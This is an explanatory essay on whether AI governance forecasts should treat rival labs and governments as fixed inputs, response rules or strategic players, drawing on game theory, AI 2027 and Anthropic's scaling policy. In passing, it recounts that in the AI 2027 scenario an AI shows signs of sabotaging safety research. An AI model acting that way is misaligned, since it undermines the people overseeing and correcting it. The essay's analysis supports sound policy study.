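# Rival developers and regulators in AI governance forecasts: fixed inputs or strategic players

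## Fixed inputs, response rules and players

A policy forecast estimates how adopting a policy would change an outcome. In AI governance, the policy might be a licensing law, a treaty, or one company's decision to hold back its next model. The outcome might be the date at which AI systems reach some level of ability, or the probability of a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system. A few companies, known as labs, build the most capable systems and compete for customers, staff and investors. Governments regulate the labs and also compete with one another. Anyone forecasting the effect of one party's policy therefore has to make assumptions about what the others will do.

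The simplest way to represent a rival in a forecast is as a fixed input, which economists call an exogenous parameter. This is a number or probability distribution that stays the same whether or not the policy goes ahead. For instance, a forecaster might assume that a rival lab will double its computing power every year. A response rule specifies what one actor does after another acts, without explaining why. An example is a rule that if the leading lab delays a release by a month, the runner-up delays by a week. The forecaster may have estimated the rule from past behaviour or taken it from the rival's own announcements. The third option is to treat the rival as a player, an actor that chooses what to do based on its aims and its beliefs about what everyone else will do. The forecaster then has to work out the response from those aims and beliefs.

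### From rocks to people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses two examples of kicking to show how a fixed input differs from a player. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill needs to know the rock's mass, how firmly it sits in the ground and how steep the slope is, none of which depends on the kicker's plans. If the target is a person, the kicker has to allow for dodging and retaliation. The victim's reaction will also depend on what the victim expects the kicker to do next.

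A response rule lies somewhere between the rock and the person. The best-known example comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair of equations, which in slightly altered notation are:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

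dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the arms of two hostile countries. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure the "fatigue" that its own arms cause, and g and h stand for old grievances. When x stops changing, the left side of the upper equation is zero and x = (ky + g)/α, so each extra unit of the other country's arms adds k/α units to x. If αβ is larger than kl, the reactions die down and both countries' arms settle at some level. If it is smaller, each reaction provokes a bigger one and the arms grow without limit.

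The equations leave out motives. Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This makes them easy to apply, but they can fail when people do stop to think. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence for stable rules of this kind in military spending. India and Pakistan appeared to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. More generally, an estimated rule summarises decisions that people took under the old conditions, and they may decide differently when a new policy changes those conditions.

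Smith also describes an identification problem. Richardson took the exponential growth of military budgets between 1908 and 1914 as support for the model, but budgets would grow the same way if each country ignored its neighbour and had an arms industry pushing for more spending. Similarly, two labs that speed up together may be reacting to each other, or both may be reacting to cheaper chips, and slowing one would slow the other only in the first case.

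### Uncertain inputs and imperfect players

A forecaster can be very uncertain about a rival and still treat the rival as a fixed input. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a traveller must choose among three bridges, one of them safe, one with a 10% chance of a deadly rockfall and one with a 20% chance of a deadly cobra. The traveller cannot know what the rocks or the snakes will do, but neither is trying to outguess the traveller. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, apply the same idea to a human opponent. A bidder in a sealed auction can suppose that the other bidder will offer some unknown fraction of an unknown valuation, put a probability distribution on each, and obtain a distribution for the rival's bid. The rival is an unpredictable person but still enters the calculation as a fixed input. A wider distribution would not change that,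 because an input is fixed if its distribution stays the same when the policy changes.

A player need not be perfectly rational. Chance's *Adversarial Risk Analysis* contrasts classical game theory, which assumes an opponent with almost limitless powers of logic, with classical risk analysis, which treats the opponent as Nature, with no agenda. Level-k thinking, as economists call it, falls between these extremes. A level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at each higher level picks the best reply to a player one level below. Banks and colleagues cite studies in which people rarely got past level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. A player need not even deliberate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, game theorists will say that somebody chose an action if an alternative was available, whether or not they reasoned consciously.

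*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied ordinary people in a stylised race and reports that unsafe development persisted even when it exposed the participants themselves to substantial risk. Their choices depended on how the rival had played so far and on who was ahead. The result is at most suggestive, because it comes from exploratory analyses and the participants were not running labs. Still, they were players in the sense used here, though clearly not purely rational ones.

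### Direct and indirect effects

The difference between the three treatments comes down to one term in a formula. Let a be the policy, for example the number of months by which a lab delays its next model. Let b be what the rival does, and let Y be the outcome. Then

dY/da = ∂Y/∂a + (∂Y/∂b)(db/da)

The left side is the total effect, which is how much Y changes for a small increase in a. The term ∂Y/∂a is the direct effect, with the rival's behaviour held fixed. The product is the indirect effect, which is how much the outcome depends on the rival's behaviour (∂Y/∂b) times how much that behaviour depends on the policy (db/da).

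A forecaster who treats the rival as a fixed input sets db/da to zero. A response rule gives db/da a value, such as Richardson's k/α. If the rival is a player, the forecaster has to derive db/da. Calibrated race models, such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), do this for developers that choose how fast to go.

The sign of db/da can matter more than anything else in the calculation. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* gives the example of Philips deciding in 1982 whether to build a plant for pressing compact discs in the United States, with Sony as a possible competitor. If a large plant would deter Sony from entering, Philips should build one. If Sony would respond to the same plant by fighting back, Philips might do better to stay out and give Sony no reason to enter.

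Setting db/da to zero is sometimes sensible. The rival may be too far behind to affect the outcome, or contracts may fix its actions for the next year. It may also be unable to see the policy, as when a lab slows down in complete secrecy. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) says the complication arises when an intelligent adversary observes one's decisions, because the probability of an event must then be conditional on one's own action.

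One argument can also treat the same actor in two ways. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for labs to slow the pace at which they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since "unpaced" Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Here Amodei treats the Chinese projects as a fixed input, running at full speed whatever American labs do. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which makes sense only if the other side can respond.

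### Two labs and a pause

The following example and its numbers are invented. Lab A is considering pausing development and has one rival, lab B. If A does not pause, both labs race.

| What the labs do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 20% |
| A pauses, B carries on | 15% |
| A pauses, B pauses too | 8% |
| A pauses, B speeds up | 22% |

A forecaster who holds B fixed at carrying on compares 20% with 15% and reports that the pause saves 5 percentage points.

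Now suppose B follows a response rule. If B matches A's pause half the time and otherwise carries on, the risk is halfway between 8% and 15%, or 11.5%, which is 8.5 points lower than without the pause. If B instead never matches the pause, and speeds up with probability s to exploit A's absence, the risk is 15 + 7s percent. A's pause then makes a catastrophe more likely once s is more than 5/7, or about 71%, because the risk rises above 20%.

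A single expression covers all these cases. If B matches with probability m and speeds up with probability s, the pause changes the risk by

−5 + 7(s − m) percentage points.

This is the total-effect formula applied to a whole pause instead of a small change. The direct effect is −5. Each step in B's speed, from pausing to carrying on or from carrying on to speeding up, adds 7 points, so 7 corresponds to ∂Y/∂b, and s − m is the average number of steps by which B responds. The forecaster who held B fixed gets the right answer if B is equally likely to match the pause or speed up. Otherwise the error can be large, because the pause's effect ranges from −12 to +2 points depending on B's response.

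### Lab B's decision

The response rule doesn't explain where m comes from. To find out, the forecaster can make B a player and ask what its managers want. Suppose they would like a joint pause but fear that A will announce one and secretly continue. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. To keep the example short, B no longer has the option of speeding up. Its managers' payoffs are as follows.

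| | A truly pauses | A secretly continues |
|---|---|---|
| B pauses | 10 | 2 |
| B carries on | 8 | 6 |

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what it expects the others to do. If B's managers were certain that A was sincere, their best response would be to pause, which yields 10 rather than 8. They would do better to carry on if they were certain that A was bluffing, since that yields 6 rather than 2. In practice they have to judge how likely each case is. Let q be the probability they give to A being sincere. Pausing then yields 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q on average, and carrying on yields 8q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 2q. Pausing is at least as good when 6q ≥ 4, so B pauses only if q is 2/3 or more.

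The forecaster's probability that B matches, m, is therefore the probability that B's managers are at least two-thirds sure of A. Suppose the forecaster has no idea how B will read the announcement and treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then m is 1/3 and the pause reduces the risk by about 7.3 points. If A invites outside inspectors in, and the forecaster then treats only values of q from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely, m rises to 2/3 and the reduction to about 9.7 points. The inspectors have cut the risk by more than 2 additional points without changing anything about A's own pause. A forecast that held B fixed would not have included this additional reduction.

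So far A's conduct has been a fixed input. If A is also a player, with payoffs that mirror B's, the forecaster can look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. This game has two equilibria in which neither lab chooses at random. If both labs pause, each gets 10 and would get only 8 by carrying on alone. If both carry on, each gets 6 and would get only 2 by pausing alone. Both labs prefer the joint pause, but the fact that it is an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that they will reach it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival states, calls this kind of situation the world of "Trust", in which both sides would rather pause together than race together, but each worries about pausing while the other races on to a risky victory.

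The problem becomes much harder if the reward for carrying on while the other lab pauses rises from 8 to 11, because carrying on is then the better choice whatever the other lab does. The only equilibrium is for both to carry on and collect 6 each, although both would prefer the 10 from a joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing whatever the other does, and so both serve five years when they could have served two. Assuring each lab that the other will pause would be enough with the original payoffs but not with the new ones, which somebody would have to change, for instance by fining a lab that carries on. Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses is about which of these two games the labs are in.

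Each lab's choice also depends on what it thinks the other lab expects. If their payoffs are symmetric, A will truly pause only if it is at least two-thirds confident that B will, so B's managers have to estimate what A expects of them to judge whether A is sincere. The encyclopedia shows where this can lead with a fugitive who must choose among the three bridges while an armed pursuer waits on the far bank. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will expect it, so the fugitive should take the rocks, but the pursuer will expect that too, and so on without end. An equilibrium ends this regress. If both choose at random with suitable odds, neither can gain by switching. With the rockfall and cobra risks given earlier, the fugitive should take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, using the most dangerous bridge most often because the pursuer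 has the least reason to guard it. The fugitive will then survive about 60% of the time.

A real question of sincerity arose on 12 September 2026, when Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei described this as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count. Altman said that OpenAI would follow suit on evaluators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The investor and former Trump official David Sacks was more suspicious or, in the terms of the example, had a low q. He said that if the labs did not go on to slow down voluntarily, it would show that they had only been seeking rules in their own favour.

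Anthropic has since taken steps that slow its own work, a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of Anthropic's next model. A lab that was only pretending to slow down would be less willing to accept such delays, so the delays give rivals some reason to raise their estimate of q, if rivals can verify them.

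Those nine hours in September don't establish db/da, though, partly because an endorsement is not a pause. The labs also had other things to react to at the time, including an Anthropic researcher's resignation with a dire public warning and members of Congress pressing for action before the midterm elections. Some of the executives might have spoken up without Amodei's essay, and db/da should include only the movement that the essay caused.

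## Forecasts that hold other actors fixed

AI forecasters have held other actors fixed by giving a rival's behaviour a single value, drawing it from a probability distribution, varying it across scenarios, or writing it into the question as a condition. In each case, the rival's behaviour changes only if the forecaster changes it by hand.

### One number for China

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story from April 2025 in which AI systems surpass people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. A race between the United States and China drives much of the plot, so the authors needed to estimate how much computing power China would have. The group's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and forecasts that these shares will stay about the same through 2027.

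For the same scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the world's supply of AI computing power from bottlenecks in the supply chain. Multiplying that supply by each country's constant share gives the country's amount. If world supply grows tenfold, so do both countries' stocks, and the United States still has five times as many chips as China. The constant shares allow for some smuggling and rising Chinese production, but the calculation would not adjust them if US policy changed.

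### Simulating the leading lab

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes the project's quantitative model, which is a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter, such as how quickly AI systems get better at choosing experiments. In each run, the computer draws a value from each distribution and combines these values with projections of the leading AI project's computing power and human workforce. It then calculates when that project would reach milestones such as an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the project's entire coding staff. After many runs, the model's probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the fraction of runs that reached it by then.

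The simulation follows a single developer. Limits on chip production, investment, recruiting or energy may slow growth in its inputs. A Chinese lab or a regulator could affect the result only through these inputs or the other parameters, and the forecaster would have to estimate the size of the effect separately.

The forecasts have moved a good deal since 2025. In the podcast interview *AXRP's Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls that when it came out, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI (the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived) was 2028. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was 2030 and Lifland's was 2032. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's had moved earlier, to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026)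 changed the dates only slightly but added two ways of estimating them, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and the other from AI companies' revenue.

The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers obsolete, will probably arrive in 2027. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up so soon.

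These revisions came mainly from evidence about the technology and corrections to the model. For example, the December 2025 model's median date for superhuman coding was about five years later than that of the model behind AI 2027. The newer model's authors attribute about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, and about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in the leading project's computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments. None of these changes involves a new prediction about what China or any government will do.

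### Reactions written into a story

The characters in AI 2027 do react to one another. China steals the leading American company's model early in 2027 because AI is close to automating coding. The theft tightens the race, and the US government gets more involved. Later, after the AI shows signs of sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. The story has a separate ending for each outcome of the vote.

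These reactions are still fixed inputs, because the authors wrote each of them once. The story doesn't show what China would do about a company with much better security, and somebody would have to write another story to answer that question. Even small changes can require a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the computing figures were fairly easy to adjust, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or making it twice as fast would have taken so much work that the authors made few such changes.

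The story's assumptions about governments also change partway through. The AI Futures Project says on its *About Us* page that major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer, and that no leading lab is likely to soon have security good enough to stop China. It expects major governments to "consider extreme moves" after April 2027 in the story. The project's role-play exercises start at that point, with people making the decisions.

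Assumptions about rivals also affect which policies look promising. Lifland says the authors tried for a while to write a happy ending that would work even if two or three months were too short to make AI safe. They gave up because they could not find realistic geopolitical assumptions that allowed a longer slowdown. This reflects how experienced forecasters see the world, but it is weak evidence that a long slowdown would fail, because their pessimism about governments was one of the inputs.

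### Sweeping over scenarios

A forecaster can prepare several scenarios instead of one and test a policy in each. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this for British officials. Its method dates from 2023, when the office chose five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, making 32 combinations. Its analysts discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 edition treats job losses and adoption as separate factors, for a total of six, and again has five scenarios.

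One of the six is global cooperation. In the "Augmented Growth" scenario, international standards keep AI systems mostly secure, while in "Take-Off" countries and companies neglect safety as they race. The scenarios leave out UK government intervention so that officials can test their own policies against them. The office gives no probabilities, so officials can see where a policy fails but cannot calculate its average effect.

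Holding other actors fixed works well for testing a retraining scheme, which is unlikely to affect whether China and the United States cooperate, but badly for testing a British proposal to host international inspections of AI labs, which is meant to change the level of cooperation. An official who tests the inspection proposal in "Take-Off" and keeps the racing fixed has assumed that the proposal will fail.

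A sweep can also vary a single input. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping US export controls on chips by testing very high values for the output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. If Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, it would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it made four million in 2027, the figure would fall to about 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster. Even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

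Testing a range this wide partly makes up for having no theory of how the rival will act. Huawei may respond to export controls by building more factories, but the conclusion still holds if every plausible response falls within the range. But China can also respond in ways the range leaves out, such as smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* makes a similar estimate conditional: Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips.

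### Conditions in the question

Forecasts of AI timelines are often conditional on governments not intervening. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI with an economic impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used the human brain and biological evolution as guides to how much computing power that would take. The median estimate was around 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to around 2040. Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt the normal progress of AI research, such as a worldwide limit on chip production.

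The November 2026 forecast is also conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Readers who want an unconditional forecast have to supply the probability of a slowdown. Suppose the forecasters mean a 60% chance, and a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push the milestone past 2027. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 60% = 45%. The forecast isn't misleading, because it states the condition, but it leaves out what could be one of the biggest influences on the date. The forecasters are also trying to make the condition false, since the same post calls for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of development.

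Forecasts can also be conditional on policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions. It points out that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. The review suggests asking instead how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

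But readers can easily mistake the answers to conditional questions for estimates of a policy's effects. In an invented example, the world may turn out calm or alarming, and a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe either way.

| | Calm world | Alarming world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that governments pause | 5% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 5% | 40% |
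| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 2.5% | 20% |

The overall probability that governments pause is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, and three-quarters of that comes from the alarming world. An accurate forecaster will therefore put the risk at 15.6% if governments pause and 8.3% if they don't. The pause appears to almost double the risk, although it halves the risk in both worlds. To find the pause's effect, the forecaster has to compare pausing with not pausing within the same world.

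When forecasters filter simulations by one feature, they also change the mix of other features. In 17% of all runs of the December 2025 model, AI systems' research judgement improved fast enough to produce an acceleration at least as steep as the one in AI 2027. Among the runs that reached superhuman coding in 2027, the figure was 35%. Filtering is suited to learning from evidence, and Lifland and colleagues used it that way. They kept the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027.

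A conditional question can also leave the rival's behaviour unclear. If someone asks when China will catch up if American labs pause for six months, one forecaster may assume that Chinese labs carry on as before, while another may expect some of them to pause too. Their answers will differ even if they agree about the technology. Whoever writes the question can specify what Chinese labs do, which makes them a fixed input, or can add a second question about how likely Chinese labs are to pause if American labs do. The answer to the second question is a response rule.

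### When fixed inputs are good enough

With fixed inputs, the forecaster doesn't need to know what Chinese officials want or what they believe about American labs, and so makes fewer assumptions about motives that could be wrong. Outsiders can also inspect the inputs easily. The AI Futures Project has put its model on a website where anyone can change the parameters, and Lifland credits outside critics with finding problems in the earlier version.

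Fixed inputs also make a forecast easy to score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. But such a score only compares the forecast with what actually happened, so it can't show whether the forecasters would have been right about what happens under a different policy.

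A forecast that treats a rival's behavior as a fixed input leaves out the policy's indirect effect, which comes from how the rival responds. This omission does no harm if the policy is secret or if the forecaster measures its effects before the rival can respond. For example, a chip ban might take effect this month, while a rival would need years to build a new factory.

A forecast that holds rivals fixed can be just as wrong in percentage terms for a small policy as for a large one, because the direct and indirect effects shrink together. The forecast can leave a rival out only if the policy is too small for the rival to notice or to bother changing its plans. Adding three days of testing before a release is probably that small.

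The policy may also have no effect on the rival's choice. If labs A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, B does best to carry on whatever A does, so a forecaster who assumes that B will carry on gets the same answer as one who models B's decision.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why relationships estimated from past data can mislead policymakers. Many economists thought a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions. Lucas argued that this pattern depended on what people expected. If a government deliberately kept inflation higher, workers and firms would come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, and much of the gain in employment would disappear.

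Suppose an outcome is y = F(x, θ), where x is something the government controls and θ is a number that summarises how people behave. The forecaster estimates θ from data collected under the old policy. But people chose their behaviour with that policy in mind, so θ depends on the policy in force, λ, and should be written θ(λ). Changing the policy changes θ as well as x, so a forecaster who changes only x will get the wrong answer.

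The inspectors at lab A are an example. A forecaster might estimate how often B matches A's pauses from many past announcements, all made without inspectors. That estimate would be right for the old conditions. If a new law then sent inspectors in, the same estimate would understate the benefit of a pause by more than 2 percentage points.

Before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies could buy them legally and had little reason to smuggle them. An analyst who assumed this behaviour would continue would have expected the controls to remove nearly all the chips they covered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total.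 The controls may still have cut that total substantially, but by less than the analyst would have predicted.

The constant 15% share has done better. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about an eighth (12.5%), although that includes computing power Chinese companies rent through the cloud, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. The constant's better performance is consistent with Lucas's argument, because the AI Futures Project's figure already included the smuggling that had developed under the existing controls and can stay roughly right while those controls stay roughly the same.

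*Why America Wins* also says, however, that Washington can tighten the controls if it starts to take an AI arms race more seriously. The 15% smuggling rate would then be a poor guide. Tighter controls would make smuggling harder, but they would also raise the price of smuggled chips in China, and so the reward for smuggling them. A forecaster can't tell from the old rate which effect would be larger.

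Politicians respond to policies too. *Powerless Predictions*, which Leicht wrote a month after AI 2027 appeared, argues that the AI safety movement's campaigns of 2023 and 2024 failed to allow for this. In Leicht's account, advocates allied themselves closely with political parties and didn't foresee the polarisation that followed, which led to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. They also didn't foresee that AI's growing economic value would change governments' incentives, which led France to turn the international safety summits away from safety. Only the first case is a reaction to the campaigns, and Leicht doesn't show that the order would have survived if its supporters had been less partisan. The second is an ordinary forecasting mistake, because governments would have noticed AI's economic value without the campaigns.

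### Forecasts that change behaviour

Publishing a forecast can also change what people do. If a forecaster announces that AI research will be automated next year, governments may believe the forecast and step in to slow the research down, which would make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon in work on election polls, showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

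Let p be the published probability that AI research will be automated next year, and let R(p) be the true probability once people have reacted to the announcement. The forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p. Suppose governments slow development more when the forecast is higher, so that

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If nobody published a forecast, the probability would be 80%. But publishing 80% would lower the true probability to 32%, and publishing 32% would make it about 61%. A published forecast of 50% would be accurate, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

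At least one such number exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap R(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. The gap is also continuous, so it must equal zero at some p, and that forecast is self-consistent.

If R jumps, there may be no such point. Suppose governments impose a pause whenever the published probability is 50% or more, and that the true probability is 10% with a pause and 80% without one. A forecast below 50% makes the true probability 80%, and a forecast of 50% or more makes it 10%, so every possible forecast is wrong. A law that tied a pause directly to a published forecast could create this problem. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, but they tie these triggers to observed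 abilities and advise against making the response automatic.

Uncertainty about the trigger can solve the problem. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%, each extra percentage point in the forecast within that range lowers the true probability by 3.5 points. R then no longer jumps, and a forecast of about 49% is self-consistent.

A forecast can also make what it predicts more likely. Suppose a high forecast that AI research will be automated attracts investment and makes rivals hurry. The chance of automation is 20% if the published forecast is 30% or less, 80% if it is 70% or more, and rises linearly in between. Forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would then all be accurate once published. A forecaster who publishes 80% would be as well calibrated as one who publishes 20%, but automation would be four times as likely.

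The best-documented example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

There is much less evidence about AI forecasts. AI 2027 reached powerful people. US Vice President JD Vance appears to have referred to it in May 2025 while discussing the AI arms race with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Lifland thinks it persuaded many readers that AI could advance quickly and drew some of them into safety work. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the same team, makes their fullest case for restraint. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a call for a verified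 slowdown by the United States and China. None of this shows that a forecast changed what any lab or government did. The direction of any effect is also unclear, since an official who expects superhuman AI in 2027 might want a treaty or might want to win the race.

The condition in the November 2026 forecast protects it from only one of these reactions. If the post helps bring about a substantial slowdown, the condition fails and nobody can score the forecast as wrong. If the post leads investors and rival governments to spend more on AI, the condition still holds and the date may move closer. To publish a self-consistent forecast, Lifland and colleagues would have to estimate R, which would require knowing how labs and governments respond to what they read.

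## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have published how they will respond to each other's actions, so forecasters can use these published rules instead of estimating responses from past behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, includes three such rules in an appendix. This version has been in force since 8 July.

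### Anthropic's three commitments

| What Anthropic must know about its competitors | What it will then do | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as that takes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
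| Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it has caught up |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

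A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests that this second test is at least close to being met, though Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies.

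The table does not cover a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic or close behind, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation. In April 2026, it added that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table leaves out.

Anthropic might instead go ahead by arguing that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

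Because of the missing row, Anthropic's response to a policy can depend on which competitor the policy affects. Suppose Anthropic is well ahead and is holding back a model. If a subsidy helped a careless competitor catch up, Anthropic would no longer be bound by its promise to delay. If a law then forced that competitor to show that its models were safe, and every other close competitor could already do so, Anthropic would again have to delay until its own safeguards were as good. A forecaster who used one average figure for Anthropic's response to competition would miss both changes.

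### Why Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge

Under the first version of the policy, from September 2023, if one of Anthropic's models passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic would not train or deploy it without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and the commitments in the table.

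Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the most careless developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It argues that a lone pause could raise the risk of catastrophe, whereas in the invented example of labs A and B, a lone pause by A lowered it.

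The net effect of a pause by a leading lab depends partly on how much that lab speeds up its rivals. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company pulls others towards better safety practices but also accelerates the field. A pause would weaken both effects. Anthropic counts the lost safety work but not the reduced acceleration, so its argument does not establish whether a pause would help or harm overall.

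Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one, and governments moved slowly. One company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND judged that its highest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

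The same announcement contains some evidence that unilateral commitments influence rivals. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But the company is judging its own influence, and all three labs were under similar public pressure at the time. Writing a framework also demands much less of a lab than pausing does, so the episode is weak evidence about whether rivals would match a pause.

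Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them makes later coordination between labs and with governments harder. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* on balance favours being honest about constraints over keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

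*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, defends the change on the grounds that the policy always allowed revisions and that earlier versions warned Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. If so, the old pledge already depended on what rivals did, and many readers were wrong to think it was binding.

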